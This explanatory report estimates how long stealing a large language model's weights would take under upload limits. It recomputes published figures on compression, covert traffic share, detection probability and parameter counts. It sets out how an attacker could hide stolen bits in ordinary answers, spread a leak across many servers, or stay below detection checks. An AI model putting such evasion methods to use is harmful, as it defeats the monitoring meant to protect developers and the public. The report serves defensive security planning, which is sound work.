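# Estimating how long it would take to steal AI model weights, and which assumptions decide the answer

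## Why theft of model weights is measured in time

The weights of an AI model are the numbers produced by its training. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can have more than a trillion weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Stealing weights from a developer's servers is a form of exfiltration, which means sending data out of a protected system without permission. This is slow for the largest models because the file is terabytes in size, and an attacker who has already broken in must still send it over a network connection that may be monitored. Time-to-exfiltration, or T, is the number of days it takes to send out a usable copy. It depends on how small the attacker can make the file, how much data the servers normally send to users, and how much of that traffic the attacker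 could use. A longer T gives the defender more chances to notice the theft.

The American research organisation RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). First, everything expensive about a model ends up in its weights. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Second, weights are easier to defend than the architecture, partly because they are much larger. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about research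 know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

Model weights are too large for anyone to memorise. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models T quantitatively for a system resembling GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). In the uncompressed reference format of 16 bits each, they take up 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. Emails and source code are usually far smaller, and they are useful in pieces. The first stolen email may be the one that matters, so a defender who notices after an hour may already be too late. The same delay may do very little harm when the thief has 3.6 terabytes to move.

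A model needs its weights to answer questions, so they sit on inference servers, the machines that produce answers for users, and those servers need a connection to the outside world. Encrypting the stored file does not fully protect them, because an ordinary server decrypts the weights to compute with them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report that often hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out of providers' data centres per day. At 300 gigabytes a day, for example, 3.6 terabytes equals twelve days of ordinary traffic, so the weights are large but could still be sent out over the network.

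### The scenario behind the estimates

Any estimate of T assumes a particular attack at a particular stage. Brown and colleagues start after an advanced persistent threat (a skilled group that stays inside a network for a long time) has compromised an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. Their model doesn't cover how the attacker broke in or how long that took. The attacker has no physical access and cannot carry the weights away on a USB drive, so everything must leave over the server's own network connection. These assumptions exclude many other attacks. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by a co-author's company, gives a count of 38 distinct attack vectors.

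The scenario assumes a competent provider that limits the capacity of its outgoing connection to what users need and inspects outgoing traffic for anything unlike a normal answer. The attacker therefore has to hide the stolen bits in ordinary-looking answers to accounts it controls, and only a fraction of each answer can carry them. Both precautions lengthen T, so the estimate does not apply to a provider that lacks them. Brown and colleagues warn that exfiltration could become far easier without upload limits.

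They also assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, and they count the theft as a failure if the defender notices before it is complete. If value instead accumulated with every stolen gigabyte, the theft would have no clear end point, and a rate of loss would be a more natural measure than T. The first assumption is plausible because a language model runs its calculations through many layers in sequence, so a copy with missing layers will not work as it stands. However, Brown and colleagues show in the same paper that further training can restore much of the quality of a heavily compressed copy, so a thief may not need every bit of the original.

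### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

To interpret an estimate of T, we have to compare it with how long the defender takes to respond and how long the model stays worth stealing. Rinberg and colleagues use those two times to distinguish three regimes.

A fast leak is over before people can intervene. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 3.6-terabyte model, each server would send 360 megabytes, or about ten minutes of video at the quality they assume. If each server has its own limit but there is no limit on the total, the leak might never trigger one.

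An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it. Estimating T precisely matters most in this range, because a team that needs a week to investigate an alarm will finish too late if T is 5 days but could finish in time if T is 50 days.

A slow leak takes months or years, and by the end the stolen model may have lost its value, depending on what the thief wants it for. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described Claude Opus 4.6 as its best model. By August its flagship was Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report. A competitor who began a 200-day theft of Opus 4.6 in February would have ended up with a superseded model. Someone who wants a model's help in building a weapon has less reason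 to care about that, because a model that was dangerous in February is still dangerous in September. The theft stops mattering for that kind of misuse only once equally capable models are freely available, so a leak may have to take several years to count as slow.

Rinberg and colleagues want to move attackers from the intermediate regime to the slow one. Their method checks whether the model would have produced each answer. An attacker must either send data quickly and risk discovery, or send only the small amount that the check cannot distinguish from normal variation. In their test on a model with 30 billion parameters, that amount was under 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which slows theft by a factor of at least 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

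The paper gives the daily traffic in its example as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits. At that rate, one terabyte would take eight days to transfer. The one-day figure is correct only if the unit is gigabytes and the attacker could initially use all of the traffic. The choice of unit changes the number of days but not the 200-fold ratio.

### Who needs the number

A developer needs T to set an upload limit, an enforced cap on how much data may leave a data centre or server per day. The developer chooses how long a theft should take and calculates the cap from that. If an attacker could use every outgoing bit, making the theft of an uncompressed 3.6-terabyte model take a year would require a cap of about 10 gigabytes a day, and a service that handles hundreds of gigabytes a day could hardly operate under it. The cap a developer can set therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker's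 usable share of traffic is 100 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

An auditor works in the other direction. The developer already has a cap and claims that it makes theft impractical, and the auditor has to find out what T the cap implies and which assumptions support the claim. A regulator is interested in timing. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Rules about reporting and inspection can only deal with the aftermath of a theft that takes a few hours, but an inspection might catch a theft under way if it takes months.

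### Upload limits, from proposal to practice

Brown and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with proposing, in 2024, to limit uploads from model servers to what legitimate use requires. Greenblatt also suggested compressing the model's answers so that legitimate use requires less uploading. RAND's report, published the same year, defined five security levels by the attackers a system could withstand. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and a literature review. For each level, the last column of the table gives a security measure from RAND's benchmark that is relevant to copying or moving the weights.

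| Level | Attacks the system can likely thwart | A relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access log or audit trail |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic attempts | Monitoring of weight copies across the organisation's network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make the weights harder to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware-enforced limits on output rate |
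| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (a claim that need only be plausible) | Complete network isolation of stored weights, except for production use |

Limits on output rate thus first appear at SL4, where the expected attacker is a capable state. Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits were an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Part of this disagreement is about quantities, especially how large a model is compared with the amount of data it outputs, and an estimate of T makes those quantities explicit.

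Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These included more than 100 security controls, among them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic. In a longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic described this control as more unusual and experimental than the rest, and as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. The announcement covers two mechanisms. First, security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, which depends on recognising the theft. Second, Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that an attacker would find it very hard to finish before being detected, even after compromising much else. More immediately, imposing any limit forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

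Anthropic listed these controls first among ten notable security controls in its February 2026 report, saying they make exfiltration of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The August report still includes them (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*), but the company has redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic's public descriptions of the controls also give no rate, so an outsider cannot calculate T from them. The safeguards also don't cover the attacker in Brown and colleagues' scenario, because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel attack chains from the scope of ASL-3. According to the August report, no frontier developer is currently secure against such attackers.

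The most demanding text so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of March 2026 from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no external connections. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap is meant for cases where every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed. According to the draft, the cap depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and an organisation needs other controls where it is not.

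Thiergart and colleagues ask each organisation to choose its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it fears, that makes exfiltration infeasible "within acceptable time scales". An organisation that follows the draft therefore has to estimate T itself and decide how long is long enough. It cannot simply copy an estimate made for a public service. The draft is meant for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, and the traffic out of such an enclave may look nothing like the traffic of a chatbot with millions of users.

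### Why the estimate needs a sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis examines how uncertainty in each input of a model contributes to uncertainty in its result. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and sees how far the result moves. In fuller versions, the analyst varies all the inputs together and calculates what share of the spread in the result comes from each one, alone or in combination with others. The purpose is to find which assumptions decide the answer, and so which are worth measuring better.

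Errors in the inputs to T can compound because the inputs multiply and divide one another. If a central estimate of 100 days rests on three inputs, each of which could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be as short as 2.4 hours or as long as about 270 years. That range runs from a leak too fast to stop to one too slow to worry about. All three errors are unlikely to push the estimate in the same direction, so these extremes should not be treated as the expected case, but a tenfold error in just one input could still turn 100 days into ten.

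Some published ranges are wider than that. Brown and colleagues take the data sent to an average user as 240,000 bits a day for a text-only service and about 9.2 billion for one that adds images, voice and video, which is roughly 38,500 times as much. Much of this spread comes from differences between products, and a developer can remove that part by looking at its own traffic. Traffic logs don't record the chance that a defender notices a hidden transfer on a given day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they consider ranges for certain inputs but attach no probability distributions to them, so their estimate can show that T might be days or years, but not how likely either is.

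## The basic formula and a recalculation of the published estimate

Brown and colleagues calculate T by dividing the number of bits a thief needs by the number the thief can get out in a day. The number needed, called the payload, is B = M × c, where M is the size of the model and c is the compression ratio. Their GPT-4-like model is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. They set c at 1/32, which leaves half a bit per parameter and a payload of 9 × 10¹¹ bits, or 112.5 gigabytes. They call this an extreme level of compression for their method.

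The daily amount depends on three more inputs. The attacker controls N accounts, and each account receives E bits a day. A fraction s of those bits can carry stolen data. Multiplying the three gives the stolen bits that leave each day, so

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Dividing bits by bits per day gives T in days. The formula simplifies the theft by assuming that it runs at a constant rate and that the attacker sends every bit exactly once. Lost or repeated bits would lengthen T.

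The formula also assumes that each of the attacker's accounts receives as much traffic as an average user. This favours the defender, because an attacker has a strong incentive to use each account heavily. If each account received ten times the average, T would be one tenth as long for the same N. An auditor should therefore ask for both the average and the maximum traffic that one account can receive in a day.

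| Input | Value | Basis given by Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, M | 2.88 × 10¹³ bits | 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits |
| Compression ratio, c | 1/32 | An extreme case for their own method |
| Attacker-controlled accounts, N | At most 200,000 | 0.2% of about 100 million daily users |
| Hidden fraction, s | At most 0.1 | A published figure for text, applied to all media |
| Daily detection probability, p | 0.1% | An assumption they call highly situational |
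| Traffic per user per day, E: text | 240,000 bits | Ten pages of 500 words |
| E: text and images | 12.24 million bits | Adds one image of 1.5 megabytes |
| E: text, images and voice | 242.64 million bits | Adds 30 minutes of audio |
| E: text, images, voice and video | 9.24 billion bits | Adds 30 minutes of high-definition video |

Brown and colleagues present these as order-of-magnitude estimates. They give upper limits for N and s, and single values for the other inputs. They cap N at 0.2 per cent of users because they think a defender would easily notice a larger group of fake accounts. Setting N and s to these limits therefore gives the shortest T possible with the other inputs, rather than a central estimate.

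### Times under the four usage profiles

With the text profile, the 200,000 accounts together receive 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits (6 gigabytes) a day. A tenth of that, 0.6 gigabytes, can be stolen data. At this rate, the uncompressed model of 3,600 gigabytes takes 6,000 days to send, or more than 16 years, and the compressed copy takes 187.5 days. The table repeats the calculation for the other profiles, keeping N and s at their upper limits.

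| Usage profile | Stolen data per day | T, uncompressed | T, compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and images | 30.6 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 23.1 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression shortens T by a factor of 32 in every row. Adding images to text shortens it by a factor of 51, because one image carries 50 times as many bits as ten pages of text. In Brown and colleagues' model, adding one image per user per day therefore shortens T more than compression does, although they single out compressibility as the factor that significantly raises the risk of theft. They also acknowledge that the usage profile has a large effect.

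The lower rows apply only if the compromised server can put data into the images, sound or video. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider could make the media on separate machines and keep the language model's servers away from the point where finished answers go out to users. An attacker on a language model server could then send data no faster than the text profile allows, however many videos the service produces.

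### Where "months to days" comes from

Brown and colleagues write in their abstract that compression cuts the time needed for a theft "from months to days". This fits only one of the four profiles, text and images, where compression cuts T from 118 days to 3.7 days. Compression cuts T from 16 years to six months for text alone, from days to hours for voice, and from hours to minutes for video.

The phrase "from months to days" doesn't depend on the exact compression ratio. For text and images, the abstract's range of 16 to 100 times gives a T between 7.4 days and 28 hours. Brown and Mazeika had already used the phrase in a 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, when the best compression they reported was 16 times. For a text-only service, by contrast, T is 60 days even with 100-fold compression.

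It depends much more on N and s. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the weights through text and images would take 1,176 days uncompressed and 37 days compressed, so the headline would become "from years to weeks". If the hidden fraction were also 0.01 instead of 0.1, the times would be 32 years and about one year. Anyone who quotes the headline should therefore add that it assumes a service that sends each user an image a day, an attacker with 200,000 accounts on it, and stolen data making up a tenth of what those accounts receive.

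### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Brown and colleagues turn T into a chance of success with one more input, the daily detection probability p. An attacker gets through the first day unnoticed with probability 1 − p, and through the first two days with probability (1 − p)², provided that p stays the same and each day is independent of the last. The chance of finishing is then

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

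With p at 0.1 per cent, the attacker has an even chance of going undetected for 693 days, and detection takes 1,000 days on average. Most of the times in the previous table are far shorter, so most of the chances of success are close to 100 per cent.

| Usage profile | Success, uncompressed | Success, compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 99.4% | 99.98% |
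| Text, images, voice and video | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |

Compression changes the likely outcome only in the text profile, where it turns a theft with about a 1 in 400 chance of success into one that would probably succeed. In the text-and-images profile, the source of the headline claim about time, the attacker was already likely to succeed without compression. Compression still cuts the chance of being caught in that profile from 11 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which is a large relative drop, but the chance was already low.

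Brown and colleagues report that the theft takes days instead of months and has a much higher chance of success, but each result is most striking in a different profile. None of the four rows describes an attack that combines the two.

These percentages also combine assumptions that fit together badly. Brown and colleagues justify the low p by supposing that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low, but the calculation has the attacker using as many accounts, and hiding as much data in each answer, as the model permits. An attacker who held back to avoid notice would have a smaller N or s and a longer T. The table is best read as showing what happens if the attacker can work at full capacity and still run only a 0.1 per cent risk each day.

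### Separating the service from the attacker

The formula becomes easier to use when it is rearranged to keep facts about the service apart from guesses about the attacker. If the service has U users, its total outgoing traffic is E × U bits a day. The attacker's accounts are a fraction N/U of all accounts, and a fraction s of what they receive can carry stolen data. The covert share is the product of those two fractions, and

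T = payload / (total outgoing traffic × covert share)

This is the same formula, because U appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. For Brown and colleagues, the covert share is 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0002, so one in every 5,000 bits that leave the service can be stolen. Their 100 million users receive 3 terabytes a day in the text profile, 153 terabytes with images, about 3,000 with voice and about 115,500 with video.

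A developer can measure total outgoing traffic at the edge of its network without knowing how many users it has or what an average user does. The attacker's access to that traffic then depends on only one uncertain number, the attacker's fraction of all users. The rearranged formula also works if the attacker's accounts draw more traffic than average, because the analyst can replace their fraction of all users with their fraction of all traffic and leave the rest unchanged.

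The idea of a covert share predates the formula. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that an attacker probably could not use most of the bits a data centre sends out, for two reasons that correspond to the two fractions. An attacker would struggle to generate a huge amount of fake traffic over a long period, even after hacking much of the data centre, which keeps N/U small. An attacker who instead tampered with answers to real users would have to avoid making them noticeably worse, which keeps s small. Greenblatt did not estimate either fraction. Brown and colleagues count only the accounts an attacker controls, so their model leaves out tampering with real users' answers. An attacker who could exploit that traffic as well would have a larger share than 0.0002.

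Dividing the payload by the covert share gives the total data the service must send to complete the theft. With a share of 0.0002, that is 5,000 times the payload. Greenblatt expected that the data sent out over the working life of a developer's best model would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, but named this ratio as the main uncertainty in the proposal. If the ratio were 1,000, the developer would retire the model before an uncompressed theft could finish. Compressing the weights by 32 times would reduce the data required to 156 times the model's original size, and the theft would finish with most of the model's working life left. This check doesn't require an estimate of daily traffic, so it is useful when an analyst knows roughly how much a model will be used in total but not how quickly.

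### Comparing the two published models

Brown and colleagues' inputs give 6,000 days for text, far longer than the one day in Rinberg and colleagues' example. Elsewhere in their paper, Rinberg and colleagues assume one terabyte of text a day, which confirms that the traffic in the example is in gigabytes. One terabyte of payload, one terabyte of daily traffic and a T of one day imply a covert share of 1, meaning that all the outgoing traffic is stolen data.

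The closest comparison is with the uncompressed text profile, since both then describe a service that sends only text.

| Quantity | Brown and colleagues | Rinberg and colleagues | Effect of the difference on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 3.6 TB | 1 TB | 3.6 times longer |
| Total outgoing traffic per day | 3 TB | 1 TB | 3 times shorter |
| Covert share | 0.0002 | 1 | 5,000 times longer |
| T | 6,000 days | 1 day | 6,000 times longer |

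The covert share accounts for nearly all of the gap. The larger model and the larger traffic almost cancel out, leaving a difference of only 20 per cent. If the two examples swapped covert shares, Brown and colleagues' text service would lose its uncompressed model in 1.2 days at a share of 1, and the theft in Rinberg and colleagues' example would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, at a share of 0.0002.

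The same substitution greatly shortens the times in the headline result. In the text-and-images profile, an attacker with a share of 1 would need 34 minutes to steal the uncompressed model and about one minute to steal the compressed one. Compression cuts the time 32-fold whatever the share is, but the fall from months to days that Brown and colleagues describe depends on the share they assumed.

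Two estimates can also be close because differences in their inputs happen to offset one another. Brown and colleagues' 3.7 days for a compressed model in the text-and-images profile looks close to Rinberg and colleagues' one day. But Brown and colleagues use a payload about a ninth as large, traffic 153 times as large and a covert share 5,000 times smaller, so one estimate does not confirm the other. An auditor can see this by comparing the three inputs before comparing the answers.

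### A ceiling and an estimate

A share of 1 gives the minimum time a theft would take, rather than a forecast. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026), a later blog post, explains the reasoning most clearly, starting from the same one terabyte of weights and one terabyte of text a day. If a connection can carry only a certain number of gigabytes a day, nobody can steal more than that in a day, however clever the attack. The one-day figure follows from the connection's capacity alone, so it holds even if every other defence has failed.

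One reader objected in the comments that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed that an attacker was unlikely to take over all of the traffic, and suggested adjusting the time to match, so that an attacker who could use 10 per cent of it would need ten times as long, as in the covert-share formula. The same reader added that a provider has to set its limit above normal traffic to allow for busy periods, and that an attacker might use the spare capacity without disturbing any customer. Rinberg expected this allowance to leave the limit within the same order of magnitude. For a true worst case, the total in the formula should therefore be the limit rather than an ordinary day's traffic.

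The traffic figure behind the one-day result is a rough guess, as the post says, and it contains an arithmetic error. Rinberg starts from about one trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and allows two bytes per token. That makes 2 terabytes, but the post gives 500 gigabytes. With the corrected figure, the remaining steps (half of the tokens are output, and OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter) give 4 terabytes a day instead of one, and the worst case falls from a day to six hours. This fourfold correction matters to a developer who is setting a limit, but it is small compared with the factor of 5,000 between the two covert shares.

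Brown and colleagues' share of 0.0002 is an assumption rather than a physical limit. It holds only if the attacker cannot obtain more accounts, more heavily used accounts or a larger hidden fraction than they suppose. The detection method of Rinberg and colleagues is meant to hold an attacker to 0.5 per cent of the traffic, a share of 0.005. Brown and colleagues assume a share 25 times smaller, even though their attacker faces no such check.

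Much of this difference comes from assumptions about who receives the data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most data that the answers could carry past their check, and they count every answer, as if the thief could read them all. Brown and colleagues count only the answers sent to 0.2 per cent of accounts. Counting every answer is the cautious choice for a security guarantee, because the defender then doesn't have to estimate how many accounts are fake. But it is too pessimistic for estimating how long a real theft would take, unless the attacker can also collect the answers sent to other people.

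A developer setting a limit can therefore treat T calculated with a share of 1 as a floor, and any longer time as an estimate that depends on what the attacker can do. For a text service of the size Brown and colleagues describe, the floor is 1.2 days without compression and 54 minutes with it. With a share of 0.0002, the estimates are 6,000 days without compression and 187.5 days with it. The true share, which lies between 0.0002 and 1, determines whether such a theft would be too fast to stop or too slow to matter.

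### Limits that Brown and colleagues state

Brown and colleagues attach no probability distributions to their inputs, and they list two other things that their model leaves out. One is the computing work of compressing the weights on the compromised servers. A defender might notice this work before any data had left, so including it would lower the chance of success, most of all for thefts that use compression.

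The formula also omits any link between the attacker's activity and the chance of detection. Because p is fixed, a faster theft is always less likely to be detected. In the compressed text profile, an attacker with 20,000 accounts needs 1,875 days and has a 15 per cent chance of success, while an attacker with 200,000 accounts has an 83 per cent chance. The extra fake accounts add no daily risk up to the cap, beyond which Brown and colleagues assume that detection would be easy.

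In the video profile, an extreme case, the compressed model leaves in seven minutes, at about 16 gigabytes a minute, and the formula puts the chance that anyone notices at roughly 1 in 200,000. That figure is unreliable because it applies a daily probability to a few minutes of very heavy activity. The formula is more credible for thefts that last weeks or months at a modest rate, although even then the risk of detection may depend on the rate. In the newer *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), evidence of a leak builds up from one answer to the next, and faster leaks are generally easier to detect.

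## Estimating how many bits would have to be sent

The simplest way to estimate the payload is to multiply two numbers:

B = parameters × bits per parameter

This is the same quantity as M × c. For example, Brown and colleagues' ratio of 1/32 corresponds to half a bit per parameter. Bits per parameter are safer to use than a compression ratio, because a ratio gives the compressed size only if the original size is known, and some developers now serve their models in much smaller formats than the 16 bits per parameter that the published ratios assume.

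### Parameter counts in late 2026

A developer can look up its own model's parameter count, but anyone else has to rely on open models, remarks by executives or indirect estimates, roughly in descending order of reliability.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest openly documented models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro's weights since November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

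K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into separate parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. A thief has to take all of them, because the model uses different experts for different texts. The size of the payload therefore depends on the total number of parameters, not the number active at once, which developers often quote because running costs depend on it.

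Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has disclosed the sizes of several models. Grok 3 and Grok 4 use a base model of 3 trillion parameters, according to a November 2025 statement quoted by Alan D. Thompson, who publishes estimates of model sizes. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Musk announced 6 trillion for Grok 5, and said in April 2026 that models of 6 and 10 trillion were in training. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article from early December, describes Grok 5 as unreleased.

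OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from the models' scores on about 1,300 factual questions. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store it, and larger models store more such facts. Li tested 93 open models of known size, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

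Even these intervals may be too narrow. An earlier version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran its code and found that it raised the scores of small models through a rounding rule that, according to the paper, was not used. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrongly answered. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as a sign that the original method was unreliable, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed doubtful questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion.

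Refusals also lower the estimates, because a model that declines to answer scores as if it did not know the answer. Li's figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion, far below the 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, and Li treats such figures as lower bounds.

Musk's disclosures allow a rough outside check. Li's line gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, about a third below the 3 trillion Musk stated. That is a good result for such a coarse method, but two models from one company with bases of the same size are a weak test.

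| Model | Parameters | Source of the figure | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Open model, listed by Li | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Developer | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Musk | 6 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | Li's estimate | 7 TB | 1.75 TB |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | Li's estimate | 9.4 TB | 2.35 TB |
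| Grok 5, unreleased | 6 trillion | Musk | 12 TB | 3 TB |

For a leading model of undisclosed size, 1 to 6 trillion parameters is a reasonable working range, with 3 trillion as the central value. Brown and colleagues' figure of 1.8 trillion, the reported size of the original GPT-4, now looks somewhat low. But sizes haven't risen steadily. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives Epoch AI's estimates of about 200 billion for GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer's next model therefore won't necessarily be larger than its last.

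### Precision and double counting

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the 4-bit version is the one Moonshot expects people to run. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the format as 4 bits in groups of 32 weights. Each group also needs a shared 8-bit scale, so the model actually takes 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1.5 terabytes in total instead of 1.4. An earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters also uses 4-bit weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

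The precision that closed developers use is harder to find out. Brown and colleagues, citing RAND, write that providers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their 16-bit size, which means 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Anthropic's description of its weights as multi-terabyte doesn't narrow this down much, because two terabytes could be 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 2 trillion at 8 bits or 4 trillion at 4 bits.

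An estimate that ignores the precision of the stored weights can count the same compression twice. Suppose an analyst applies Brown and colleagues' ratio of 1/32 to the 1.4-terabyte K3 file, which already stores the weights at about 4 bits per parameter. The result is 44 gigabytes, or an eighth of a bit per parameter, which is far below anything they tested for capability. Their ratio is relative to 16-bit weights and leaves half a bit per parameter, so the correct payload is 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bits, or 175 gigabytes. The mistake makes both the payload and T a quarter of what they should be. If the weights were stored at 8 bits, it would make them half of what they should be. Converting every published ratio into bits per parameter before using it avoids the problem.

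Compression also helps a thief less when the model is already stored at lower precision. If Brown and colleagues' GPT-4-like model were stored on the server at 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a thief who compressed nothing would have to send 0.9 terabytes instead of 3.6. In the text-and-images profile, that would take 29 days instead of 118. Compressing to half a bit per weight would still bring T down to 3.7 days, but the reduction would be 8-fold instead of 32-fold. A provider that moves from 16 to 4 bits to save money therefore loses three quarters of the delay against a thief who copies the file without compressing it.

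A model trained for 4 bits per parameter may not shrink as far as one trained for 16, because training at low precision may already have removed some of the redundancy that compression removes. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a public version of K3 at about 2.5 bits per parameter, which would come to roughly 875 gigabytes if that average held for the whole model. QuantTrio reports that this version produces 57 tokens a second for a single user, which shows that it runs but not how much of K3's ability it kept.

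### How far lossless compression goes

Lossless compression allows the exact original to be rebuilt, but it saves fairly little space. *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch at the network company Cloudflare, reports shrinking the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by about 22 per cent, to roughly 12.5 bits per parameter.

The structure of a 16-bit weight limits how much lossless compression can save. One bit gives the sign, eight bits (the exponent) give the order of magnitude, and seven bits give the precise value. The sign and the precise value look like random data, which can't be compressed. The exponents are so repetitive that about 2.6 bits would be enough to record each one. Each weight would then take about 10.6 bits, so even ideal coding of every exponent would save only about a third. If someone claims a c below about 0.66 for 16-bit weights, the copy has almost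 certainly been altered, unless they have found patterns between weights that this calculation ignores.

An analyst should not take a further 22 per cent off the size of a 4-bit model, because that saving comes from eight-bit exponents and K3's format has only two exponent bits per weight. Moonshot AI also calls K2 Thinking's 4-bit weights "lossless", but it uses the word more loosely. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights, but Moonshot AI claims that it doesn't reduce the model's quality.

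### Brown and colleagues' experiments

To get well below 4 bits, a thief has to accept damage to the model and repair some of that damage through further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open Qwen2 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. The last column of the table shows how much of the original model's lead over guessing remained in the copy.

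| Model and repair | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | None | 56.5 | 100% |
| Repaired with 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 97% |
| Same | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 95% |
| Same | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | None | 70.5 | 100% |
| Repaired with 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 89% |
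| Same | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 80% |
| Same | About 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 52% |

The paper's results table labels the rows with the fewest bits "low compression", although they are the most heavily compressed.

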